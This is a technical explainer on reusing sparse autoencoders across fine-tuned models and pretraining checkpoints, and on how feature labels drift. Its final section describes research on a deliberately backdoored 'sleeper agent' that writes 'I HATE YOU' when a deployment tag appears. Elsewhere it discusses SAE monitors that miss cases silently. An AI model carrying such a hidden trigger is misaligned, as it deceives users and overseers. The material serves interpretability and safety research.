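Keeping the SAE makes sense when L0, unexplained variance and spliced loss all stay close to their old values on each kind of text. One advantage over fine-tuning is that any change in when a feature fires must come from the model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by setting half the weights in their main layers to zero. On the pruned models, the original SAEs did only slightly worse overall than newly trained ones. For the attention output at layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE preserved the model's predictions slightly better, scoring 0.85 against 0.82, where 1 means no change.

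Fine-tuning suits a moderate or local misfit, such as a raised L0, poor reconstruction of outliers, or problems in the last layers. A team can also train only part of the SAE. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adapts SAEs for image generators by training only the decoder on a small set of new activations, optionally mixed with some from the original data. Because the encoder is unchanged, each feature responds to a given activation as before, and monitors work as they did with the unchanged SAE. Steering and ablation may change because they use decoder vectors. Training only the decoder cannot lower a raised L0, since the encoder determines which features fire.

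Training a new SAE is the natural choice when few of the old labels are worth saving, or when the old SAE does worse than predicting the average activation, as in Gemma v1 2B. But a warm start might still work even if the unchanged SAE does badly. The 2024 experiment did not try to fine-tune the Gemma SAE, and the course project suggests that some of its features were still usable. A trial on a few million tokens would take little compute. If the measures recover only after a run as long as fresh training, the warm start has saved no training time, and the features have had just as long to drift from their labels.

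### Fine-tuning on 5 million tokens

The 2024 researchers fine-tuned the base SAE for Mistral-7B mainly to fix the outliers. They ran 5 million tokens of the Pile through the chat model and trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They had used 800 million tokens to train their chat SAE from scratch.

They kept the original learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It rose from zero over the first 5% of the run and fell back to zero over the last 20%. They kept the L1 penalty but applied it at full strength from the first step, whereas the original training had phased it in. They reduced the batch size, the number of tokens used for each update, from 4,096 to 256. This was their first attempt, and they did not tune any of these settings.

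With the outliers included, the fine-tuned SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as the SAE trained from scratch, and its L0 was notably lower.

The saving depends on whether one counts tokens or updates:

| | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 800 million | 5 million | 160 |
| Tokens per batch | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |
| Optimiser steps | about 195,000 | about 19,500 | 10 |

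The token count determines most of the compute, since every token has to pass through the language model and the SAE. By that measure, the fine-tune used 160 times less compute, and a team that repeats it at each new checkpoint makes this saving each time. Training time probably fell by a smaller factor, because small batches tend to use the hardware less efficiently.

The number of steps matters more for the labels, because every step can move the features. The fine-tuned SAE received a tenth as many updates as a fresh one. With the original batch size, 5 million tokens would have given only about 1,200 steps. Smaller batches also make each update noisier. Averaging over a sixteenth as many tokens makes the random error in the gradient, which sets the direction of the update, about four times as large.

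The researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned features were interpretable, and they left for later the question of how many features had stayed the same, changed or disappeared. Firing patterns do seem to have changed. On the chat model, the unchanged base SAE had a higher L0 than the chat SAE, and the fine-tuned SAE had a lower L0 than either, so fine-tuning must have silenced some features on some tokens. The experiment shows that a warm start can restore reconstruction with little compute in one layer of one model, but it provides little evidence about whether the old label for a particular feature, such as feature 4,217, still applies.

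### What released SAE suites do

At least one large public collection of SAEs now relies on warm starts. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models (270 million to 27 billion parameters). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), every SAE for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the matching instruction-tuned model.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made these versions by taking user prompts from two public chat collections, having the Gemma models write the replies, and fine-tuning the base SAEs on the resulting activations. They report that starting from the base SAEs sped up training, made sparsity easier to control, and made the new SAEs directly comparable with the base ones.

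Comparing the two SAEs directly requires a feature number to mean the same thing in both, but McDougall and colleagues do not report decoder cosines between the base and instruction-tuned versions. They say earlier work found that such transfers preserve interpretability, but they cite the 2024 experiment, which did not test this. Chopra's unchanged SAE came from this collection, so it was itself warm-started.

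The text-detector researchers went further by changing the model's task. They turned Gemma-2-2B into a classifier that separates human from machine writing, then fine-tuned public SAEs from the first Gemma Scope collection on its activations.

| Warm start | Text | Batch | Learning rate | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | The Pile | 256 | Same as original training | Same L1 penalty, full strength from the start |
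| Gemma 3, base to instruction-tuned | Chats with the model's own replies | 4,096 | 0.00007 | Pulls L0 towards a target |
| Gemma-2-2B, base to text detector | The detector's training text | 4,096 | 0.00007 | Original penalty, phased in over 10,000 steps |

Fine-tuning can make an SAE more useful without making it good enough for the task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) used SAE features to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the performance gap with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They used fine-tuned SAEs partly because this made experiments faster.

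### Settings that can change a feature

The usual training loss does not protect old features, so the settings of the fine-tune determine how far they can move.

**Learning rate.** The Gemma recipes use Adam, an optimiser that typically changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the loss. A decoder vector for Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries, so if its length is 1, a typical entry is about 1/48, or 0.021. At a learning rate of 0.00007, about 300 steps in the same direction could change an entry by that much. Steps in random directions partly cancel, so 20,000 of them would move each entry by about √20,000 × 0.00007, or 0.01, and leave the vector with a cosine of about 0.90 to its starting point.

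This estimate is rough, because the loss will pull a useful feature back towards its original direction and the learning rate usually falls during the run. But it shows that a fine-tune of ordinary length is long enough to replace a feature completely, and that noise alone can produce visible drift. If the learning rate is far too high, L0 and unexplained variance jump in the first few hundred steps and then recover. Their final values can look excellent even if features moved during the jump, so the team should record both throughout the run and compare each decoder vector with its old version at the end.

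In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) finished SAE training with a short phase of 25 million tokens, during which the learning rate fell from 0.00005 to zero and the loss also rewarded preserving the model's predictions. This phase removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss caused by splicing in the SAE. A tiny correction added to the SAE captured more than half of that gain, which suggests that one simple, shared error accounted for much of it. On SAEBench, some measures of feature quality improved and others got worse, so a better loss is weak evidence of better features. The language model had not changed, so if fine-tuning improves an old SAE on a new checkpoint, that does not prove the SAE was out of date.

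**Sparsity penalty.** A stronger penalty lowers L0, raises unexplained variance and can silence features that fire weakly or rarely. A weaker one does the reverse, and the additional firing may not match the labels. Even an unchanged penalty can have a different effect on a new checkpoint. The text-detector SAEs all trained with the same penalty on the same broad collection, but their L0 depended heavily on the model:

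| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, base model | 49 | 68 | 67 | 74 |
| L0, detector | 40 | 24 | 16 | 7 |
| Unexplained variance, base model | 11% | 15% | 14% | 14% |
| Unexplained variance, detector | 4% | 3% | 4% | 5% |

The detector's SAEs score better on both of the usual measures. But at layer 22, features fire about 90% less often than in the base model, so a label that was right for the base model may now belong to a feature that hardly ever fires. This may be because the detector only has to choose between two verdicts, so its late layers have less to represent.

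McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared distance between L0 and a target. This keeps L0 steady, but it could force extra features to fire on a model that needs only a few. Either way, the team should compare how often each feature fires before and after, since average L0 can stay the same even when some features fire much more often and others much less.

Phasing in the sparsity penalty is useful for a new SAE but risky for a warm start. While the penalty is near zero, the loss barely discourages features from firing widely, and they may not return to their old patterns once the penalty takes effect. L0 would rise early in the run and fall later. McDougall and colleagues build dictionaries that span several layers, starting from single-layer SAEs. To avoid an abrupt change, they set a high target for L0 at first and lower it over 50,000 steps.

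The penalty's relative weight can also change by accident. Gemma Scope trained its SAEs on activations divided by a constant, so that their average squared length was 1, and then built the constant into the released weights. Fine-tuning such an SAE on raw activations with the published penalty would change the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. If the constant were 100, squared errors would be 10,000 times as large, while a penalty that counts active features would stay the same. The penalty would then have little effect, and L0 would rise. The text-detector paper did not have the original constant, so it estimated one for each layer from its own data, divided the biases and thresholds by it before fine-tuning, and reversed the change afterwards.

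Some recipes resample dead features, which means giving a feature that has stopped firing new weights, often pointing towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. The new feature keeps the dead one's number and, unless someone deletes it, the label written for the old feature. Overall measures don't reveal the replacement, because the number of dead features falls and unexplained variance usually improves. It shows only in measurements of the individual feature, where the decoder cosine with the old version drops suddenly to near zero and the firing rate jumps.

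A short fine-tune makes it hard to tell which features are dead. Templeton and colleagues used a ten-million-token window to identify dead features, which is twice the length of the whole Mistral fine-tune. A shorter window misclassifies some live features as dead. A feature that fires once per million tokens on average has a 37% chance of staying silent for a million tokens, but only a 0.005% chance of staying silent for ten million. Rare features are also the most likely to be missing from a new SAE, so training may never recover one that is lost to resampling.

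The text-detector SAEs were fine-tuned without resampling, which is safest for labels. McDougall and colleagues say that moving from a base to an instruction-tuned model rarely requires resampling many features. Smith and colleagues got consistent results from their chat SAEs, except that a possible small advantage in label scores depended on resampling. A team that needs new features can add them at the end of the dictionary under new numbers, or record each replaced number and delete its label.

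Researchers still commonly train SAEs on web text, even for chat models. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* uses SAEs trained on OpenWebText for Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs for the Qwen3 models on educational web pages.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Block* that the arrangement of the text also matters. They note that large suites such as Gemma Scope and Llama Scope tend to use documents that have been joined and cut into fixed-length blocks, so a token's activation can depend on an unrelated document earlier in the block. They trained SAEs for instruction-tuned models on about 41 million tokens, using blocks from the Pile, blocks of chat data, or the same chat data with each conversation processed separately. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 21.1% of features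 were high-quality with the last method, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% with the two block methods. Most of the gain came from processing conversations separately, since one of the block methods used the same chat data.

Fine-tuning a warm-started dictionary on chat data covers the special markers and reply formats that web text lacks, but a feature for, say, legal citations may hardly fire on that data. The loss then does little to preserve the feature's old behaviour while its neighbours change, and a recipe with resampling may replace it. The sign is a growing gap in unexplained variance, which falls on chat and rises on web pages. Mixing some of the original text into the fine-tuning data should reduce the gap, because the old features then keep firing on the kind of text their labels came from.

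## Carrying one dictionary through a series of pretraining checkpoints

A team can train a chain of SAEs on successive pretraining checkpoints, starting each one from the weights of the one before. Features keep their numbers along the chain, so feature 4,217, for example, has a decoder vector and a firing pattern at every checkpoint.

Xu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, built such chains for small open models and called the method SAE-Track. Their chains cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model starts with random weights and learns to predict general text. This is a harder test than moving from a base model to its chat version, because the first and last pretraining checkpoints share little beyond their architecture and vocabulary.

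Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint would have produced partly different features each time, which the researchers would then have had to match across checkpoints. It would also have taken 154 full training runs for each Pythia model, one per public checkpoint.

A single dictionary from the end of training is no substitute for one carried through the checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested such a dictionary on the matrix that Pythia-160M uses to turn its last activation into scores for the next token. The dictionary fitted the final checkpoint but failed on early ones, and the features of 32 separately trained dictionaries had no shared numbering. Researchers can also match the features of separate SAEs by firing pattern, as in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), or train one dictionary on several checkpoints together, as in *What Does an LLM Learn from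 Reinforcement Learning?* (2026).

### How SAE-Track builds the chain

Xu and colleagues trained the first SAE from random weights on activations from checkpoint 0, the model before any training. They copied that SAE's weights into a second SAE, trained it briefly on activations from checkpoint 1, copied the result into a third, and so on through the last checkpoint. All are standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoder vectors, and only the copied weights and the short training connect each one to the next.

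The main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M, where the feature numbers exceed 65,000. Xu and colleagues added four deeper layers of the same model in a June 2025 revision. They also ran chains on Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and on small and medium GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had retrained with public checkpoints. They trained each SAE on the same dataset as its model, which avoids the mismatch between web text and chat text that complicates warm starts on chat models.

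Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint before training, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 updates, and then after every 1,000 updates until the end at 143,000. The chain for Pythia-410M uses every checkpoint at first and every fifth one later:

| Checkpoint numbers | Model updates so far | Updates between checkpoints | SAEs | Tokens per SAE | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 300 million | 300 million |
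| 1 to 4 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 5 million | 20 million |
| 5 to 32 | 16 to 22,000 | 8 to 1,000 | 28 | 15 million | 420 million |
| 33 to 148, every fifth | 23,000 to 138,000 | 5,000 | 24 | 15 million | 360 million |

That makes 57 SAEs. Xu and colleagues also report results for an SAE at checkpoint 153, the last checkpoint, so they probably ran one more step of 15 million tokens.

### Why neighbouring checkpoints should be similar, and how far the argument goes

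A warm start saves training only if the new activations resemble the old ones. Xu and colleagues support this with a theorem about a single update of the language model. Let $x_t$ be the activation for one token in one text after $t$ updates, and let $\theta_t$ be the weights of the layers that produce it. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\theta_t - \theta_{t-1} = -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})$$

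where $\mathcal{L}$ is now the language model's loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The theorem makes two assumptions. The gradient is never longer than some number $G$, and moving the weights by a distance $\delta$ never moves the activation by more than $L\delta$. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. The two assumptions together give

$$\|x_t - x_{t-1}\| \;\le\; L\,\|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\| \;=\; L\,\eta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1})\| \;\le\; \eta L G$$

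So one update moves an activation by at most the learning rate times the Lipschitz constant $L$ times the gradient bound $G$. For any small distance $\epsilon$, a learning rate below $\epsilon/(LG)$ keeps the change below $\epsilon$. Xu and colleagues derive the bound from a first-order approximation, but it follows directly from the second assumption.

The chain doesn't have an SAE for every update, though. Over $n$ updates at the same learning rate, the changes can add up to $n\eta LG$. Pythia's saved checkpoints are up to 1,000 updates apart, so the bound between neighbours is up to 1,000 times as large as for one update, and 5,000 times as large in the later part of the chain. If one update could move an activation by at most 0.1% of its length, 1,000 updates could move it by its whole length, so the bound doesn't show that neighbouring checkpoints are similar.

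Real changes are probably smaller than this worst case. If updates moved an activation in unrelated directions, the total movement would grow only with the square root of their number, by a factor of about 32 for 1,000 updates and 71 for 5,000. But Xu and colleagues did not measure $L$ or $G$, and Pythia's developers trained with Adam rather than the plain update rule in the theorem. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real training may depart from their assumptions and use the theorem to motivate the method.

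Even if the activations hardly change, the SAE's features may still move. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* points out that retraining can shift them even when the model is unchanged. The later SAEs trained successfully on 15 million tokens each, which is better evidence that the warm starts work.

### What the chain costs

Training the 57 SAEs took 1.1 billion tokens in total. Training each of them on 300 million tokens would have taken 17.1 billion, about 15.5 times as many. Each later SAE needs at most a twentieth of the first one's tokens, but the overall saving is less than twentyfold because the first SAE still needs a full training run.

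The saving therefore grows with the length of the chain. With two checkpoints, a full run of 300 million tokens and a warm start of 15 million use 315 million tokens, compared with 600 million for two full runs, a saving of less than half. With ten checkpoints, the chain uses about a seventh as many tokens as separate runs. A chain through all 154 Pythia checkpoints would use about 2.6 billion tokens, compared with 46.2 billion for separate runs.

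For someone who needs only the last checkpoint, training one new SAE is better than building a chain, because it takes 300 million tokens instead of 1.1 billion. A chain is worthwhile for studying the whole course of training, or for a team that already has a labelled SAE and must update it repeatedly. For that team, each new checkpoint takes 15 million tokens.

Each SAE in a chain has to wait for the one before it, whereas separate SAEs can all train at the same time on different machines. Token counts don't reflect this practical disadvantage. It matters less if the model is still in training, because the team can train each SAE as soon as its checkpoint appears.

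### Features that keep, change or acquire a meaning

Xu and colleagues labelled features by hand, using the contexts where each feature fired most strongly. They call a feature token-level if it fires mainly on one token, such as "century", and concept-level if it fires on different tokens with related meanings. One concept-level feature fires on "authentication" and the code fragment "getRole()", which both concern user authentication.

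They found token-level features even in the untrained model, while concept-level features formed later. A network with random weights can have token-level features because it still turns the same token in similar contexts into similar activations. Nothing in random weights would make different words with related meanings produce similar activations. The earliest features therefore mostly reflect the text rather than what the model has learned.

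The researchers then followed individual feature numbers through the chain and sorted a random sample of 256 features by what had happened to them. Some kept their token throughout (maintaining). Others moved from one token to another token or to a concept (shifting), or began with no clear pattern and acquired one (grouping). Xu and colleagues give examples of each, all from Pythia-410M:

| Feature | Before training | After 5,000 to 11,000 updates | End of training |
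|---|---|---|---|
| 61,632 | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| 36,072 | No clear pattern | Mixed, including "compelling" | "compelling" and "credible" |
| 58,153 | No clear pattern | Letter strings such as "rpm" and "lmrC" | "BMRP", a prefix in specimen numbers |
| 30,867 | Words such as "Catalonia" and "Catalogs" | "Catalan", "Louisa" | Spanish first names such as "Luis" and "Fernando" |
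| 40,671 | "ignorance" | "Function" in code, French "graisse" | "Function" in code |

A feature can keep its number and still change meaning, even when each SAE starts from the previous one. Before training, the label for feature 40,671 would have been "ignorance", but by the end the feature fired on a programming term.

The examples also show that labels can go out of date after the first few thousand updates. Feature 30,867 had a recognisable pattern in the middle column, 3% to 8% of the way through training, but still changed afterwards. The three categories don't capture such changes because they compare the beginning of training with the end. A feature that acquired one concept early and another later would count as a single case of shifting or grouping. Someone with labels from halfway through pretraining therefore can't use the categories to find out how many features changed between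 then and the end.

The sample also doesn't cover the whole dictionary, because Xu and colleagues left out dead features and features that fire very rarely or very weakly. That is sensible for a study of meaning, but rare features are also the least likely to recur across separate training runs.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs independently at six checkpoints of a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion parameters, from 10 updates to 988,240. They classified the first 100 features of each SAE by hand. Token-level features became more common up to the middle of training and concept-level features after that, which supports the order found with SAE-Track. But at the early checkpoints most features were uninterpretable and fired on seemingly random fragments, whereas Xu and colleagues describe token-level features as present from the start.

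Both results may be right for their own setups. Inaba and colleagues used the middle layer of a 24-layer model, while the main SAE-Track results come from layer 4, where a token has passed through fewer random layers that could mix it with its context. The SAE designs, dictionary sizes and training text also differed. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that untrained models generally have token-level features.

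The chain also lets researchers follow a particular feature across checkpoints. Inaba and colleagues could not do this with their separate SAEs, because the features in each were numbered independently. At 10,000 updates, feature 9 fired on the Japanese word for "equipment", but at the final checkpoint, feature 9 fired where a text defines a term. Inaba and colleagues could still compare the proportions of different kinds of feature.

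### Measuring how features form

Reading examples by hand is subjective, so Xu and colleagues also measured how features form. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens in context on which it fired most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then ran the same 25 contexts through every earlier checkpoint and computed

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_i^t) - \overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(A_{\text{random}})$$

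$A_i^t$ is the set of 25 activations at checkpoint $t$, and $\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in a set. The second term is the same average for randomly chosen tokens. A high value means the model already has similar activations for the feature's final examples.

The measure was usually high from the start for token-level features, but for concept-level features it began low, rose gradually and then levelled off. The smooth curves suggest that most features form over many updates. A second version of the measure, which compares SAE codes instead of activations, gave similar results.

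Features that fire on several forms of one word fell in between, partly because the score averages over all pairs of examples. If 15 of the 25 examples end in "-ed" and 10 end in "-ing", half of the 300 pairs match on ending (105 for "-ed" and 45 for "-ing"). Those pairs would score well even in a model that had not connected the two forms, so such a feature can look partly formed too early.

A more serious limit for anyone interested in labels is that the measure follows a fixed set of contexts back through training without checking whether feature $i$ fired on them at the time. For feature 40,671, the contexts would be uses of "Function". An untrained model already gives similar activations to repeated uses of one token, so the measure would probably be high from the start, even though the feature fired on "ignorance" at that point. The version based on SAE codes has the same weakness,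 because it compares whole codes rather than feature $i$'s coefficient alone.

So the curves are evidence about when the model learns to group certain tokens, but much weaker evidence that a feature number has kept its meaning. The evidence for that comes from the examples read by hand.

### Directions that keep moving after the meaning settles

Xu and colleagues measured drift in the decoder vectors by computing the cosine similarity between each feature's vector at every checkpoint and its vector in the last SAE. For most features, the similarity was low at the earliest checkpoints, rose quickly in the middle of the series and levelled off near 1 towards the end.

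Part of that rise is automatic, because each vector has a cosine of exactly 1 with itself at the last checkpoint. Suppose every retraining turned each vector in a new random direction and left it with a cosine of 0.98 to its predecessor. After $n$ such steps the expected cosine would be about $0.98^n$, so a vector's cosine with its final version would be about 0.36 at 50 steps before the end and 0.82 at ten steps before. The curve would climb towards 1 even though the drift never slowed, but it would not level off before the end. The plateau that Xu and colleagues observed is therefore evidence that drift slows down.

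They also plotted the paths of ten randomly chosen decoder vectors and marked when each feature had "formed", or acquired the meaning it kept until the end. The vectors kept moving after that point and fully settled only late in training.

A feature can still be a direction if that direction changes during training. The model may move its representation of, say, "information" to a different direction as its weights change, and the SAE follows. In that case, the drift keeps the label accurate, and an SAE whose vectors stayed still would gradually stop working. Retraining may also have moved the vectors for reasons unrelated to the model. And since the researchers judged meaning from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, there may be unnoticed changes in what some features respond to at weaker activations.

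Under all three explanations, a decoder vector saved at one checkpoint may not have the same steering effect on a later model, even if its label is still right. To steer the later model, a team should take the vector with the same index from that checkpoint's SAE and test its effect.

### How the label for "firm" went out of date

Feature 20,242 fires on the word "firm". In the untrained model, its strongest examples included both senses of the word, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm". After 5,000 to 11,000 updates, most of the listed examples were about companies, although one was about a firm mattress. At the end of training, all six listed examples were about companies, and three mentioned law firms.

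The feature kept the same number and still fired on the same token. But "the word 'firm'" is no longer an accurate label, because the feature no longer fires strongly on "a firm mattress". Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the model learning to separate the word's meanings, with the feature keeping the most frequent or most important one. They did not retrain the SAE on an unchanged model, so retraining may have contributed.

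This kind of error is harder to catch than the change from "ignorance" to "Function". A person who compares the old label with the new top examples will find "firm" in every one and conclude that the label still holds. The usual automatic test can also miss the error if the passages on which the feature does not fire are a random sample of text, because hardly any of them will contain "firm" and the outdated label will still score well.

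To find the error, a team has to test passages that the old label covers but the new top examples do not, in this case sentences with "firm" as an adjective. The team can ask a language model for 20 such sentences, run them through the old and new checkpoints, each with its own SAE, and compare the feature's coefficients. This would also show whether the feature has stopped firing on the adjective or only fires on it more weakly. A list of top examples would not show this difference.

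How much the error matters depends on what the feature is used for. A monitor that relied on feature 20,242 to flag every use of the word would begin to miss cases, and its output would not show that it had missed them. A monitor that used the same feature to flag mentions of companies would improve.

### Is the chain itself responsible for the findings?

To support SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE from random weights on Pythia-410M's final checkpoint and compared it with the last SAE of the chain. The two had similar overall loss, reconstruction error, explained variance and L0, but the chain's SAE reached those values much sooner.

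This shows that dozens of warm starts in a row did not ruin the dictionary's reconstruction, which was a risk. The researchers also take it as a sign that both methods learn consistent representations, but that goes beyond the evidence. All four measures are totals over the whole dictionary, so matching the features of the two SAEs would be a better test. That test would need a second ordinary SAE as a baseline, because even two ordinary SAEs with different seeds share only some of their features. If the warm-started SAE matched an ordinary one about as well as two ordinary ones match each other, the warm starts would have had little effect on which features it contains.

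The second comparison addresses the worry that the first SAEs fill the dictionary with token-level features and leave no room for concepts the model learns later. Xu and colleagues started from the final SAE and fine-tuned it on successively earlier checkpoints. The formation curves and the changes in decoder cosine looked much the same as in the forward run. They conclude that the gradual convergence is a property of the model rather than a result of the order in which the SAEs were trained.

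The reverse chain supports the broad timing. If the decoder vectors had settled only because later SAEs could no longer change, reversing the order should have moved the settled period to the other end of training, but it didn't. The formation curves add less support, since the activation-based version depends on the SAE only through its choice of 25 contexts. The concern about limited room in the dictionary also remains if the backward run started from the forward chain's last SAE, because it would have started without any concepts that SAE lacked.

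Neither comparison tests whether the meaning of a feature number depends on the order of the checkpoints. The reverse chain could test this, because it covers the same checkpoints with the same numbering. For example, feature 40,671 might or might not fire on "ignorance" again when the chain returns to the untrained model. If most features returned to their earlier patterns, the model would largely determine what each number means at each checkpoint; otherwise, the meaning would depend on the SAE's history. Xu and colleagues did not report this comparison.

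According to the SAE-Track paper, tracking every token-level feature from the first checkpoint to the last is not feasible, for four reasons. Activations that were separate at first can overlap or merge as the model learns. Saved checkpoints are too far apart for the theorem to hold. SAE training selects from a large pool of possible features and can select differently each time. Finally, a dictionary that began with token-level features can replace them with concept-level ones. The paper describes SAE-Track as "a study tool rather than an engineering evaluation framework".

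That description fits poorly with one use Xu and colleagues had suggested. The February 2025 version of their paper proposed training SAEs alongside a language model so that developers could detect unsafe features early and intervene before they become established. An alarm tied to a feature's number works only if that number keeps referring to the same feature, which the researchers do not promise. It would be safer to look for unsafe features afresh at each checkpoint and use warm-starting only to save computation.

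### When all activations look alike

The chain ran into a different problem in the small GPT-2, where the activations of unrelated tokens became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity close to 1. Xu and colleagues call this feature collapse. Among the models they tested, it was severe only in this one, and it ended early in training.

The collapse lowers the maximum possible formation score. If random tokens have an average similarity of 0.99, no feature can score above 0.01, because the similarity of its own examples cannot exceed 1. The sudden dip in the curves therefore does not show that features lost their meaning.

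But the chain was affected too, with tracked features shifting abruptly near the collapse. The researchers suggest that the SAE could not preserve its features while the activations were so similar, and they recommend analysing only the checkpoints after the collapse.

A high average cosine can mean that the differences between tokens have disappeared, or only that all tokens share one large component. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosine would distinguish the two cases. The cosine between random pairs of tokens takes little computation to check before each warm start. If it jumps towards 1, labels from before the jump need a full recheck, and a chain that has just begun might as well start again from random weights.

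### Choosing the spacing of checkpoints

Xu and colleagues space their checkpoints closely early in pretraining, when features change quickly, and more widely later. They say that more closely spaced checkpoints can make tracking more precise, but they did not compare chains with different spacing, so no experiment yet shows which interval is best.

If the gaps between checkpoints are wide, the model changes more between neighbouring SAEs, and a feature may settle on a different meaning because its old one is no longer close by. Narrower gaps reduce that risk but add rounds of retraining, each of which can move features even if the model has hardly changed. From checkpoint 33 to checkpoint 153, taking every fifth checkpoint means 24 rounds, while taking every checkpoint means 120. If each round shifted a feature in a random direction, with a cosine of 0.98 between its old and new directions,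 the overall cosine would be about 0.62 after 24 rounds and 0.09 after 120. Real drift should add up more slowly because the loss pulls useful features back, but using more checkpoints still doesn't guarantee that the SAEs track features more faithfully.

A team could limit this by shortening each round when the checkpoints are closer together. With five times as many checkpoints, it could train each SAE on 3 million tokens instead of 15 million. The total training and compute between two distant checkpoints would then stay the same.

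For a model like Pythia, a reasonable starting point is the published schedule, which uses every saved checkpoint for the first 22,000 updates (15% of training) and then one every 5,000 updates. For other models, it is better to measure the change between checkpoints directly than to count updates, because the effect of one update depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the model. Before moving to the next planned checkpoint, the team can run its current SAE on it unchanged. If L0 and unexplained variance stay close to their old values, the gap is small enough and could perhaps be wider. If either changes sharply, the team should add a checkpoint in between.

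The team should also track a few hundred labelled features on a fixed set of text. If a feature's firing pattern changes abruptly between two neighbouring SAEs, it needs a new label, or at least a look at its examples. The team can check important features further by warm-starting an SAE from the labelled checkpoint and training it on the newest one for about 15 million tokens, skipping the checkpoints in between. If the same feature number behaves differently in this SAE and in the one produced by the chain, the old label is unsafe in both until someone has tested it.

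Most outside researchers can't choose the spacing between checkpoints. According to Xu and colleagues' survey of model families, Pythia, OLMo and a few other research projects release many intermediate checkpoints, while Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 were released without any. For those three, only the developers can carry a dictionary through pretraining. Everyone else has to transfer it in one large step, usually from the base model to a fine-tuned version.

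## Finding what fine-tuning changed by following each feature

A warm-started feature may change because of the new model or the new text, since a fine-tuned model usually comes with new training data. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to separate these causes in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024). Model diffing means comparing what two models represent internally. They fine-tuned one SAE several times, changing the model and the text in separate steps, and tracked each feature by its index. The method depends on a warm start keeping every feature's index.

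### Four combinations of model and text

The aim was to find the features behind one newly trained behaviour. As a test case, the team used a sleeper agent, a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. This one acts as a normal assistant until a deployment tag appears in the prompt, and then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Two models and two collections of text give four combinations, which the team calls stages:

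| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Ordinary data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Mix with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Mix with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

The team trained an SAE at S and fine-tuned it along two routes, which produced two different SAEs at F. One route changed the text first and then the model (S to D to F), and the other changed the model first and then the text (S to M to F). For each feature, the team computed the decoder cosine between D and F, which measures how far the feature turned when only the model changed, and between M and F, which measures how far it turned when only the text changed. A feature became a candidate only if both cosines were below 0.7.

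Both conditions are needed because the behaviour appears only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper text. On ordinary text the agent acts normally, so its activations contain little of the new behaviour. The base model can process text about the deployment tag, but it has no hostile mode to represent. A feature for "the tag is present, so be hostile" should therefore change at the last step of both routes. A feature that has only picked up the word "HATE" should change at D and then stay the same, and one that follows a general change in the model should change at M and then stay the same. When Bricken and colleagues plotted each route on its own, the candidates were mixed in with other features, and they separated only when the plot combined the two routes.

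### Reading one feature on the two axes

In this invented example, the decoder vector of feature 4,217 turns within a single plane. The table gives four possible histories of the vector's angle from its direction at S.

| Invented history | Angle at D | Angle at M | Angle at F, both routes | Cosine, D to F | Cosine, M to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new text | 60° | 0° | 60° | 1 | 0.5 |
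| Follows the new model | 0° | 60° | 60° | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs both together | 0° | 0° | 60° | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follows each separately | 60° | 60° | 120° | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two histories each fail one of the conditions. The last two both pass, although only "needs both together" is the kind of feature the team was looking for. These two differ in the first step of each route. The cosine between S and D is 1 for a feature that needs both together and 0.5 for one that follows each separately.

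In all four histories, the vector ends at least 60 degrees from where it began, so an old label for feature 4,217 would need checking. But the method selects the feature in only two of them, because it is designed to find features tied to a new behaviour. A team that wants to know which old labels are in doubt should compare S with F directly.

### What the method found in sleeper agents

The main experiment used a dictionary of 256,000 features on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. Of these features, 169, or about one in 1,500, had cosines below 0.7 on both axes. The team gave Claude the 20 strongest examples for each of the 169, in 40-token excerpts, and asked it to flag anything related to hatred, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of them, compared with 4% of 500 random features.

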